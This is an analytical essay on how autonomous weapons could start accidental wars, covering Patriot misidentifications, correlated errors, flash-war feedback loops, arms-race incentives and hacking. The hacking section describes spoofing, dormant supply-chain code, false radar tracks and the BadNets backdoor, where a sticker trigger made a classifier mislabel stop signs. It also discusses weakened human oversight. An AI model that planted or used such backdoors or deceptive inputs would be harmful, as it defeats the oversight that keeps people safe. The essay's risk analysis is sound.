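The wider investigations found underlying problems behind these events. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers did not fully fix the problem and training did not include warnings about it. In a briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air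 had weakened. Hawley had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. After 35 years working with Patriot, he concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, nonetheless judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same airspace, so the two wrongful shootdowns amount to a rate of roughly one in 20,000. But they also made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. A weapon that almost never misjudges a friendly aircraft can still fire a large share of its shots at friends if nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The effect is most extreme on a peaceful border, where every shot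 the drone fires is a mistake because none of the passing boats is attacking.

### The gun at Lohatla

A 2007 accident in South Africa was first described in the debate about military robots as a computerised gun firing on its own side's soldiers. On 12 October, during an exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatla, a twin-barrelled 35mm anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. The next day, Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) repeated a newspaper report that a "computerised" gun had swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty. ITWeb reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch.

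The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a much less futuristic account, reported in *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007). Technicians had just repaired a stoppage. All the guns were in manual mode, with their barrels clamped to stop them moving sideways. One gun still swung left, and one of its barrels fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. Those figures cannot be right, because they imply a heavy cannon firing at least 7,200 rounds a minute. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds.

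In January 2008 the board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that a connection between the lever for the gun's hand motor and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

The board and the police both ruled out software and human negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, was sure there had been negligence. He said the gun apparently lacked its end-stops, which keep it from turning beyond a set arc and would also have cut its power. Both he and the board could be right, since a pin can break on a gun without end-stops. According to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), an expert from the military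 publisher Jane's had proposed a different mechanical cause, a shell jammed in the breech, and said it was "not a robot gone out of control". An army investigating itself has reason to blame a manufacturer, but the sheared pins in other guns are good evidence for the army's explanation. In 2009 the blog Mind Hacks still blamed the deaths on a software error in a "robot cannon".

The gun selected no target, so Lohatla isn't a case of an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong people. It shows how unreliable the first explanation of a weapons accident can be, even when the weapon, the witnesses and the victims all belong to the same army. A rival government deciding within an hour how to respond would have had only the early account, which blamed the computer. The sheared pins also show that a fault in one weapon can exist across a whole fleet.

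### How much harm before somebody stops it

Scharre, who helped develop the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is more interested in what happens after they fail than in how often they fail. He uses the term *damage potential* for the harm a weapon could do before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's power, range and ammunition supply, how fast it attacks, and how long its operators need to notice the failure and intervene.

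He compares four ways of attacking radars, two of them hypothetical. All four could use the same sensor and software, so they could make the same mistake in identifying an enemy radar.

| Weapon | Human approval | Time in the air | What one faulty weapon could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | Before each launch, at a known or likely radar | About 4½ minutes | One wrong target |
| Harpy, the radar-hunting drone that destroys itself | Before launch, for a wide area only | Over 2½ hours | One wrong target, with more time and space in which to find it |
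| Reusable drone with approval (hypothetical) | Before each shot | Hours | One wrong target before the operator can refuse further shots |
| Reusable drone without approval (hypothetical) | None after activation | 8 to 24 hours | Wrong targets until its ammunition runs out |

Human approval may not prevent the first mistaken shot in any of these cases, because the operator may be relying on the same false label as the machine. But he can refuse to authorise another shot after the first explosion, so Scharre describes the human as a fail-safe who limits the damage. The Harpy has another restraint. Its operators cannot get it back, so they launch it only when they have decided to use force. A reusable drone, however, can go on patrol before any fighting has begun. Scharre points out that if it needs no approval to fire, its operators may have handed it the decision to start hostilities.

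The danger grows with the number of identical weapons. If 50 drones run the same software and carry four missiles each, a flaw that affects all of them at once could hit the wrong targets with 200 missiles. People make terrible mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers along a front would all make exactly the same one.

### A one-in-a-million error

Suppose a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly firing each time it judges an object, and that each judgement is independent of the others. If *p* is the chance of an error and *N* the number of judgements, the chance of at least one error is

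1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Over a million judgements, the chance of at least one error is about 63%. It is below 100% because some runs of a million will contain two or three errors and others none. A hundred drones that each judge 100 boats a day would make a million judgements in 100 days, and after a year the chance of an error would be about 97%. These numbers are made up, but the Defense Science Board made the same point about the real Patriots. With about 60 batteries and 41,000 sorties, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could kill somebody.

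Now suppose that the errors are perfectly correlated. All 100 drones look at similar boats in the same light, and whatever misleads one misleads all of them. They make 10,000 joint judgements instead of a million separate ones, so the chance of any error in 100 days falls to about 1%, but when an error occurs, all 100 drones fire together. The average number of wrongful attacks is one in both cases. If errors are independent, the owner has a fair chance to learn from a single sinking and ground the fleet, but correlated errors give no such warning. A neighbour that loses many boats in the same minute will also find it very hard to believe that the cause was a malfunction. In the formula for accidental wars, correlation makes incidents rarer but raises *a*, the chance that the rival blames the owner's government.

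The same reasoning applies to the person who checks the machine. If the machine makes a mistake one time in a million, the operator misses one in every 100 of those mistakes, and his errors are independent of the machine's, the combined error rate drops to one in 100 million. If automation bias leads him to approve whatever appears on the screen, his errors are correlated with the machine's, and the combined rate stays at one in a million.

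Testers would also struggle to show that a weapon is this reliable. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million independent trials without an error, in conditions like those the weapon will meet in service. Nobody can stage that many realistic naval crises. Simulations could run that many trials, but they would cover only the situations their designers thought of.

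### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these "normal accidents", meaning that they follow from how the system is built, not that they are frequent. They result when a system is both *complex* and *tightly coupled*. A system is complex if its parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that a failure spreads before people can work out what is happening.

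His standard example, which Scharre retells, is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. A pressure valve then opened as it should but stuck open, and its indicator also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

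The Tornado shootdown followed a similar pattern. Broad criteria, a power failure that gave no warning, missing codes and a communications set still in transit were each survivable, but together they left a crew with one minute to decide and a false label for the aircraft. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents. If Perrow is right, adding safety devices can help only up to a point, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Rival weapons that react to each other would make the coupling even tighter.

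Other researchers reply that some organisations run dangerous, complex systems for years with very few disasters. Hawley summarises the work of Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who call them *high-reliability organisations*. Their examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. People there expect things to go wrong, pay attention to small anomalies and catch errors before they grow. On this view, the Patriot accidents happened because the Army had encouraged crews to trust the system without question, drilled them in routines and moved them to other jobs before they became expert.

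The two positions are partly compatible. Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen eventually but not how often, so a good organisation might extend the time between them from one year to 50. But air traffic controllers and deck crews practise their real task every day and learn from thousands of near misses, while the crew of a border weapon may wait years for its first true emergency. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units still did not qualify as high-reliability organisations, and that tests of new software still produced errors like those of 2003. With no operator in the loop, fewer people would be there to notice small anomalies.

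### Frightened and tired people

Scharre accepts that autonomous weapons may still fail less often than weapons under human control, at least in the conditions their designers planned for. A machine doesn't panic or get tired. Hawley supports highly automated defences against large salvos of missiles, where people could not decide on every shot fast enough.

In a recent case of human error, on the night of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea mistook two American Super Hornets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship cruise missiles. It shot one down and narrowly missed the other, Task & Purpose reported. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew wrongly believed that the link and the identification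 friend or foe (IFF) system were working, and that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets were tagged "unknown". In findings published in December 2025, the Navy called the incident preventable despite months of attacks on the strike group, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

The case supports both sides. People fired at two friendly jets during a tense night, but they relied on electronic tracks and tags, much as the Patriot crews had, so a fully automatic ship with the same faulty data might have fired too. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly aircraft without firing at it.

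A fair comparison of people and machines would need the number of wrongful attacks per decision for each, in similar conditions. Armies rarely publish such numbers. The Ukrainian figures on AI-guided drones count successful strikes and don't measure how often a drone picks the wrong target. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems that operators cannot repair once a weapon is in service. It recommends certification before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress would have shared evidence of when a system is likely to fail.

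Even if autonomous weapons make clearly fewer errors per decision than people, they could still cause more wrongful attacks by making more decisions. If a drone makes half as many mistakes per decision as a sailor but makes ten times as many decisions, it will cause five times as many wrongful attacks. Cheap weapons that can patrol all day make such an increase in decisions likely.

The best argument for machines is that they have no lives to protect. The Patriot crew fired at the Tornado partly because they thought they were about to be hit. A navy could program an uncrewed vessel not to fire until it has been hit, and accept losing a vessel now and then to avoid a war. Few captains could ask a crew to wait that long. But waiting would give up the quick reaction that navies automate their defences to get, and a commander who expects a real attack would have a strong reason to switch the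 rule off.

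## How could two automated forces escalate against each other?

If an autonomous weapon hits a rival whose own weapons return fire without human approval, that counter-attack may set off another. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term *flash war* for a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks that runs too quickly for people to step in. The name comes from flash crashes, sudden market falls that trading programs worsen by reacting to each other's trades.

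A fault may cause the first shot, but two systems can then escalate even if each works exactly as its designers intended. Running the systems against each other could reveal dangerous interactions, but rivals keep their software secret, because an enemy who knew that a defence treats ten approaching drones as an attack would send nine. Paul Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that even an army whose systems work well in testing does not know how they will interact with the enemy's. In a white paper on military AI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called such interactions "impossible to model" and considered them the greatest risk in the field (EFF 2018).

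### The $23.6 million textbook

In April 2011 a textbook on insect genetics, *The Making of a Fly*, was on sale on Amazon for more than $23.6 million. Two booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, set their prices with software. Bordeebook charged 1.27059 times profnath's price, and profnath charged 0.9983 times bordeebook's, so each round of repricing raised both prices. CNAS's *When ‘Killer Robots’ Declare War* (2015), an essay from a Washington think tank, uses the case as a warning about autonomous weapons.

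Each rule was reasonable by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Michael Eisen, a biologist who tracked the prices daily, guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. If so, it would have to buy a copy once a customer ordered one, so it needed to charge more than the going price.

When both sellers had updated once, the price had risen by a factor of 1.27059 × 0.9983, or about 1.268. From a starting price *P*₀, the price after *n* rounds is therefore

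*P*ₙ = *P*₀ × 1.268ⁿ.

The price grew by a factor of 1.268 each round, doubling roughly every three rounds. If the book started at $100, it took about 52 rounds to reach $23.6 million.

Prices keep rising only if the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1, and each seller knew only its own multiplier. If the competitor had charged 0.75 times bordeebook's price, bordeebook's rule would have made prices fall.

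The same arithmetic applies to weapons. Suppose two states, East and West, answer every attack with a fixed multiple of the force they just received. East's multiple is 1.5 and West's is 0.8. West could sincerely call its rule de-escalation, because it always hits back with less force than it received. But each round of two attacks multiplies the force by 1.2, so after ten rounds the attacks are about six times as large. For the attacks to shrink, West would need a multiple below about 0.67, and it can't calculate that limit without knowing East's multiple.

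In other ways the book is a poor model of combat, partly because the loop was slow. Adweek quotes Eisen as saying that profnath changed its price once a day. At that rate, 52 rounds would have taken over seven weeks. People had plenty of time to intervene but weren't looking. Eisen blamed algorithms without a "built-in sanity check", according to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*.

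The loop was also easy to end. Someone at profnath noticed the price and cut it to $106.23, and bordeebook's software followed it down to $134.97. One person at one firm could stop the loop without losing anything, whereas an army that stops shooting first may lose the forces it has held back. In the sceptics' favour, drones run out of missiles, while a price can keep rising for ever. An automatic exchange of fire will therefore end on its own unless the rules on either side bring in heavier weapons.

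### Fourteen seconds on 6 May 2010

The stock market's Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 is a closer parallel because it was fast and involved real losses. American share prices were already down by more than 4% that day when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then rebounded, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. Writers on weapons often treat the two falls as one. Defense One (2015), for instance, reported that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes.

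At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The company's selling program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This reselling raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

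In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-Mini had by then lost 5% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software automatically halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price recovered. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate two weeks later for the exchange's owner, CME Group, described a rally of more than 40 points in the three minutes after the halt. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery of the whole share market that day. The company has an interest in praising its own safety device, but the timing supports its claim.

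The cause of the crash is still disputed. *Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law commentary by an army officer, a mathematician and a military ethicist, goes too far in treating high-frequency trading as the primary driver. According to *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of the exchange's records, high-frequency firms did not cause the crash and traded just as they had on the three days before. This finding is more worrying for weapons, because software that had caused no trouble all week helped deepen a crash when the conditions around it changed. A long record of safe patrols might therefore be a poor guide to how autonomous weapons would behave in a crisis.

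Someone may also have pushed the market on purpose. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in west London, with manipulation that included placing huge orders he planned to cancel. One of the regulators held him significantly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers. A person who understands how automated systems react to each other can manipulate them without controlling any of them.

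### Why nobody can halt both armies

Markets call such a halt a *circuit breaker*. The New York Stock Exchange adopted its first in 1988, after the October 1987 crash, and exchanges added breakers for individual shares after 2010. These did not prevent another flash crash in August 2015. But all trades on an exchange go through its computers, so a halt stops every trader at once. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices.

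No institution can impose a pause on two armies. Scharre (CNAS, 2018) observed that battlefields lack such fail-safes, and he told 80,000 Hours that there is no way to "call timeout". The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law attributes the problem to the lack of central control. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it needs hours at best to meet and cannot switch off anybody's drones. Governments could agree in advance to build in pauses, but each would have to trust the other's software to carry them out.

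A state could install a circuit breaker in its own forces alone, but the Flash Crash shows why this may not be enough. When prices began to fall sharply, many high-frequency firms' safety systems took them out of the market. This protected each firm but removed buyers when the market most needed them, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for a penny. The exchange's pause worked because it applied to buyers and sellers alike. In combat, a pause on one side leaves the other side's weapons firing. It could still help if the rival's weapons only return fire, because they would have nothing to respond to, but the state that pauses has no way of knowing whether they are programmed that way.

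### Five minutes on a disputed border

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which rival states guard their borders with millions of drones. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by tightening the rules for defence and writing them directly into the software. One violation then triggers an automatic response, which crosses one of the other side's red lines and triggers another response, and so on.

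In a smaller hypothetical case, two forces, East and West, patrol a disputed mountain border with armed drones. Each drone is allowed to return fire. If East loses a drone, its control software sends the twelve nearest ones to cover the gap. West's software treats more than ten armed drones within five kilometres of the border as an attack and strikes the vehicles that launched them. East's artillery automatically shells any launcher that fires into its territory. The times below are measured from the first shot.

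1. *0:00*: an East drone mistakes sunlight flashing off a West drone for a missile launch, and shoots it down.
2. *0:10*: a second West drone destroys the attacker.
3. *0:20*: East's software sends twelve drones to cover the gap.
4. *1:45*: the twelve come within five kilometres of the line, and West fires missiles at the trucks that launched them. Four East soldiers die.
5. *2:50*: East's radar traces the missiles to their launchers, and its artillery opens fire. Nine West soldiers die.
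6. *5:00*: on each side, a duty officer gets a general on the telephone.

Only the first shot was a mistake. East's rule for covering gaps moves drones within East's own airspace, so a lawyer who checked it would have found nothing aggressive in it. West's engineers set their threshold at ten drones because they had never seen East send that many at once. If East's programmers had written "eight" instead of "twelve", the incident would have ended with two drones lost.

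In the formula for accidental wars, the rules push *r*, the chance of a forceful response, close to one. Somebody decided to respond months earlier, without knowing what they would be responding to. A person could in principle have vetoed each step, but Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* cites psychological research to argue that people need at least a minute to make a sound decision. The first three steps took 20 seconds. Before anyone died, the only gap longer than a minute was while the twelve drones were in flight, and an officer watching them would have needed to know West's threshold to see the danger.

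Scharre thinks human soldiers have an advantage here because they can follow ambiguous orders, such as "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war." A lieutenant in West's command post might have guessed that the twelve drones were coming because one had just gone down, and waited. A program with a fixed threshold can't do that. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, objected that newer systems aren't limited to fixed thresholds, and that a language model, an AI system trained on text, can take the stakes into account and learn to be cautious. That may be so, but the evidence from simulations so far is mixed. East's rules would also still be secret, so West's model would have to guess at them.

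At five minutes, East's generals have a log showing a missile launch by West, East's own justified shot, and then an attack that killed four of their soldiers inside East's territory. West's generals have a log showing an unprovoked shot by East, a rush of drones towards the border and an artillery barrage. Both logs are accurate except for the missile launch, which never happened, and in each the other side looks like the aggressor.

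After automated systems exchange fire, people still decide whether to go to war. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) describes border patrol systems that start firing on one another by accident, after which governments decide to begin a war or widen one. Critch and Tsimerman add that a leader who tries to reverse the process looks weak to the public. Their own story ends with almost everyone on Earth dead, but they wrote it to show how this could happen, not to forecast it. They give little reason why dozens of governments would fail to stop the fighting over what must be months. Their claim about looking weak is more plausible for the first day, when the public knows that soldiers have died but not why.

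Cheap drones may make such encounters more frequent. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that armies that risk few soldiers will fight more "low intensity" conflicts with rivals of similar strength, and that these can grow into wider wars. But the absence of soldiers can also limit escalation, because a government can ignore the loss of a machine. In the border example, the exchange becomes hard to forgive only when it reaches the trucks.

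### Why armies would hand over the decision

Even if such loops are dangerous, both states may be reluctant to keep a person in charge of every shot, because the faster side may win. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of autonomy and nuclear risk, autonomous systems would have an edge over human-controlled ones because they react sooner, and countries may respond in dangerous ways. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked how America would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make worse decisions but make them faster. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found the case for AI especially compelling in space and cyberspace, "where speed is of the essence", according to slides by Scharre (2018).

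Game theorists would recognise a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, higher numbers are better for the state concerned, and the numbers are made up.

| | West keeps human approval | West automates |
|---|---|---|
| **East keeps human approval** | East 3, West 3 | East 1, West 4 |
| **East automates** | East 4, West 1 | East 2, West 2 |

East does better by automating whatever West does. If West keeps human approval, automating gets East 4 instead of 3 because its drones will shoot first. If West automates, automating gets East 2 instead of 1 because it would otherwise lose every duel. West faces the same choice, so both automate and get 2 each instead of the 3 they could have had. The point each loses represents the added risk of an accidental war. Secrecy makes this worse because neither state can see whether the other has changed its software, so each has to assume the other has already automated.

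The dilemma depends on the numbers, though. If shooting first gained East very little, automating alone might be worth only 2.5, because East would still carry the risk of accidents. East would then have no reason to automate first. Scharre also describes strong resistance inside armed forces. Senior American officers generally want people in the loop, even though official policy doesn't require it, and he expects the shift to machine-speed warfare to take decades if it comes. In his view, what works on the battlefield will decide the matter.

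So far the battlefield evidence is ambiguous. Navies automated their defensive guns because missiles arrive too fast for people to respond, which supports the argument from speed. But Ukraine and Russia have automated their drones mainly because of jamming. Jamming gives each side a reason to automate regardless of what the other side does, and it doesn't require the drones to shoot first.

Keeping a person in the loop may not slow escalation much. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law gives the example of software that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land that joins Poland to Lithuania, and proposes several responses. Like the Patriot crew, a commander with only minutes to act cannot verify the warning, so he may pick one of the responses within seconds.

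### How much does speed matter?

Most wars move more slowly than software because troops take weeks to assemble, ships take days to arrive, and cabinets need time to debate. If a missile needs half an hour to reach its target, a defender gains almost nothing by deciding in one second instead of 60, but gains a good deal by waiting for a second sensor to confirm the warning. On this view, automation can determine the pace of escalation only where weapons arrive faster than people can decide.

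To estimate roughly how much difference this makes, we can add the time one side takes to decide to the approximate time its weapon takes to arrive, then compare the totals for a person who needs a minute to decide and a machine that needs a second.

| Weapon | Travel time | With a person deciding | With a machine deciding | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | 30 minutes | 31 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.03 times |
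| Cruise missile fired from 300 km | 20 minutes | 21 minutes | 20 minutes | 1.05 times |
| Small missile fired from 5 km | 17 seconds | 77 seconds | 18 seconds | 4.3 times |
| Attack over a computer network | 0.1 seconds | 60 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 55 times |

The objection therefore holds against the idea that distant powers could fight a whole war before anyone noticed. It is weak at a border or in a narrow strait, where rival forces are a few kilometres apart, and in cyber operations. It would also be weak for lasers and other weapons that hit almost instantly.

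The table also overstates how much time slow weapons give a defender, because his time starts when he detects the attack, not when the enemy launches it. The Tornado had been in the air long before the Patriot crew saw a threat on its screen, but the crew had only about a minute to respond. A cruise missile that flies low enough to stay hidden until the last 15 kilometres also gives its target about a minute.

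A fast exchange between machines can also start a slower conflict between governments. If two states' automated cyber defences attack each other's networks and one of them disables an air-defence radar, the other government may read this as preparation for an air raid. Its generals then have hours to decide how to respond, but they can still deliberately choose a bad response. An accidental war can therefore begin even if only its trigger is fast. The political decisions that the objection relies on come after people have died and, as on the imaginary border, each side blames the other on the basis of its own records.

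Automation can also give leaders more time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* mentions this possibility alongside its warnings, and lists better military communications as one benefit. Software that compares many sensors could expose a false alarm in seconds, leaving leaders the rest of the half hour to think. An army could adopt such software without letting any weapon fire by itself.

Nobody has yet recorded a flash war, and apart from war games and simulations, the case that one could happen rests on reasoning and on comparisons with financial markets. Navies have had automatic guns for decades without a flash war, but that record is a poor guide to what would happen if two rivals set attack drones to return fire automatically. The naval guns fire at incoming missiles and aircraft, and crews have seldom used the automatic modes in combat. A gun that only destroys incoming missiles gives a rival's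 gun nothing to shoot at, so two of them cannot escalate against each other. Escalation would require both sides to have weapons that automatically strike whatever launched the attack. Some weapons already in service find their own targets on the ground, as the Harpy does with radars. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count at least 24 models of drone, in 16 countries, that circle an area and then dive into a target, though governments and makers are often vague about whether anybody has used them without human oversight.

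## How could hacking start a war?

Malfunctions happen at random, so most will happen when relations are calm and both governments can be patient. A hacker can wait for a crisis, pick the target that will cause the most outrage and make several weapons fire at once. In the formula for accidental wars, these choices raise both *a*, the chance that the rival blames the government whose weapons fired, and *r*, the chance that the rival responds with force. The war is still accidental for the two states fighting it, because neither government ordered the attack that started it.

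The worry that military robots could be hacked is nearly as old as the debate about them. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy, listed the risk that an enemy might capture or hack American robots and turn them on American forces. When a hacked robot attacks its own side, its owner at least knows that something is wrong with it, but a neighbouring state that comes under attack has no such sign that the robot was hacked.

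### What an intruder can change

A hacker can change the orders a weapon receives, the signals it senses, the software and data its makers built it from, or the warnings that prompt it to fire.

To change a weapon's orders, a hacker has to get into the control station or the network that connects it to the weapon. With a remotely piloted drone, the hacker would then have to keep steering until the shot. With an autonomous weapon, the hacker needs to send only one false order, such as a new patrol area or a longer list of permitted targets, and the weapon carries out the attack itself. A cyber unit from a rival or a third state might manage this from abroad. A terrorist group would more likely need an insider with a password. Access could also come through what the US Defense Department calls a *near-sider*, an unauthorised person who gets physically close to a system, such as a visitor touring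 a warship. The state under attack would see a competent strike by its neighbour's aircraft, whoever had sent the order. Removing the radio link would prevent most of these attacks, but then nobody could recall the weapon.

Spoofing, which Leys also calls behavioural hacking, exploits the way a weapon reacts to what it senses, so the intruder doesn't need access to the weapon's computers. In his hypothetical example, Hamas puts a targeting radar on the roof of a school to lure an Israeli Harpy, the drone that dives into radars. The Harpy would be working properly, but Israel would have fired the first shot, and fired it at a school. Armed groups as well as states can afford this method, though they usually need to get a transmitter or a decoy within range.

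A spoofed weapon may strike on the wrong side of a border, and its owner's records may mislead both governments. If someone fed the border drone a false position, its flight log would wrongly show it in its owner's waters. The owner might hand over that log in good faith, but the neighbour, whose radar had tracked the drone on the wrong side of the line, could reasonably conclude that the log was forged.

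Tampering with the software or data takes more patience. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) points out that states can plant malicious code in peacetime and leave it dormant for a future crisis, and that the code could get in through weaknesses in the supply of components. He is writing about the control of nuclear forces, but code could enter conventional weapons through their suppliers too. This method suits a state intelligence service or an insider at a contractor.

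An intruder can also tamper with the examples a machine-learning system learns from. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road-sign classifier that worked normally until someone put a particular sticker on a stop sign, which it then labelled as a speed-limit sign. Testers would miss such a flaw in ordinary tests because they don't know which sticker to try. In a weapon, the same trick could make every drone of one type misclassify the same kind of boat on the same day, and the resulting attacks would look to the victim like a coordinated salvo.

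A hacker could also corrupt the warnings a weapon relies on instead of the weapon itself. On the imaginary mountain border, West's software attacked when more than ten armed drones came close, so a hacker could make it fire by adding eleven false tracks to its radar picture. The side under fire would see an unprovoked attack, while West would sincerely claim self-defence. Acton notes that a radar's owner knows an attack has begun when the radar is bombed, whereas a good cyber weapon can pass for a malfunction or supply false information. Stuxnet, a virus reportedly made by the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant while the monitoring equipment showed reassuring readings. Breaking into a military radar network probably takes a capable state.

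A false warning can take much less work if it only has to reach a politician. In 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. According to the scholar James Johnson's essay *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, published by the Modern War Institute, Pakistan's defence minister responded by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious. The two countries share no border and had no forces facing each other, so the minister's mistake did little harm. The same story would have been more dangerous during a stand-off between India and Pakistan.

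### An Iranian prize and a helicopter in New Mexico

On 4 December 2011, Iranian media announced that Iran had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American surveillance drone, about 225 kilometres inside its border with Afghanistan. Days later, state television showed the aircraft almost intact, with banners hiding its underside.

An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that month that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's control link and then fed it false satellite positions, so the autopilot landed it in Iran while steering for its base in Afghanistan. He said an altitude error of a few metres had damaged the drone's belly. American officials said the drone had malfunctioned and denied that Iran had brought it down.

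The engineer's account explains why the aircraft survived and why the banners were there. But American military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which an outsider can jam much more easily than forge, and he gave no evidence that anyone could check. A drone that lost its link and glided down by itself might also have survived. Iran had the aircraft and the United States had its data up to the loss of contact, but outsiders still can't tell from the public record whether hacking or a fault brought it down. Even if the engineer was right, his colleagues made an unarmed aircraft land, not a weapon fire.

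In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his team from the University of Texas at Austin made a small hovering helicopter descend without breaking into its computer. In a demonstration at White Sands in New Mexico, held with the government's permission, they sent it false satellite-navigation signals from more than 600 metres away. Its autopilot calculated that it was rising and took it down, and a safety pilot had to intervene before it hit the ground.

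The helicopter was a civilian model that relied on unencrypted signals. Military receivers are much harder to fool, and moving an aircraft does not by itself make it choose a new target. False satellite signals would also not affect a drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures, as the Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia reportedly did. But many cheap drones carry civilian receivers. Jamming and spoofing in the war in Ukraine have since sent armed drones far off course, in some cases apparently into NATO airspace.

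There is no confirmed public case of someone hacking an autonomous weapon and making it attack a target the hacker chose. That is somewhat reassuring, but such an attack could have gone unreported, because both the weapon's owner and the hacker would have reasons to keep it secret.

### What testers found in American weapons

Better evidence comes from tests in which the Pentagon asked people to break into its weapons. In October 2018 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a review of such tests from 2012 to 2017. Nearly all the major weapons that reached operational testing in those years had weaknesses that could make their missions fail. Testers often took full or partial control with fairly simple tools. In one case, two people took an hour to get in and a day to gain full control.

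One test team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Another could watch the operators' screens live and manipulate the system, and a third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test.

For accidental war, the findings about detection matter more than those about passwords, because an owner who doesn't know about an intrusion can't warn anyone. One test team worked unnoticed for several weeks, and so did another that made its activity obvious on purpose. When testers rebooted one system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, software correctly detected the intruders, but its warning light was always red, so the crew ignored it. Several systems recorded the intrusion in logs that nobody read.

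The weapons were still in development, so their makers had a chance to fix the problems before anyone used them. GAO couldn't name the weapons because of secrecy, and it did not single out autonomous ones. It describes testers seizing terminals, altering data and forcing shutdowns, but not making a weapon fire. Some programme officials also said the tests were unrealistic because testers had design information that an enemy would lack.

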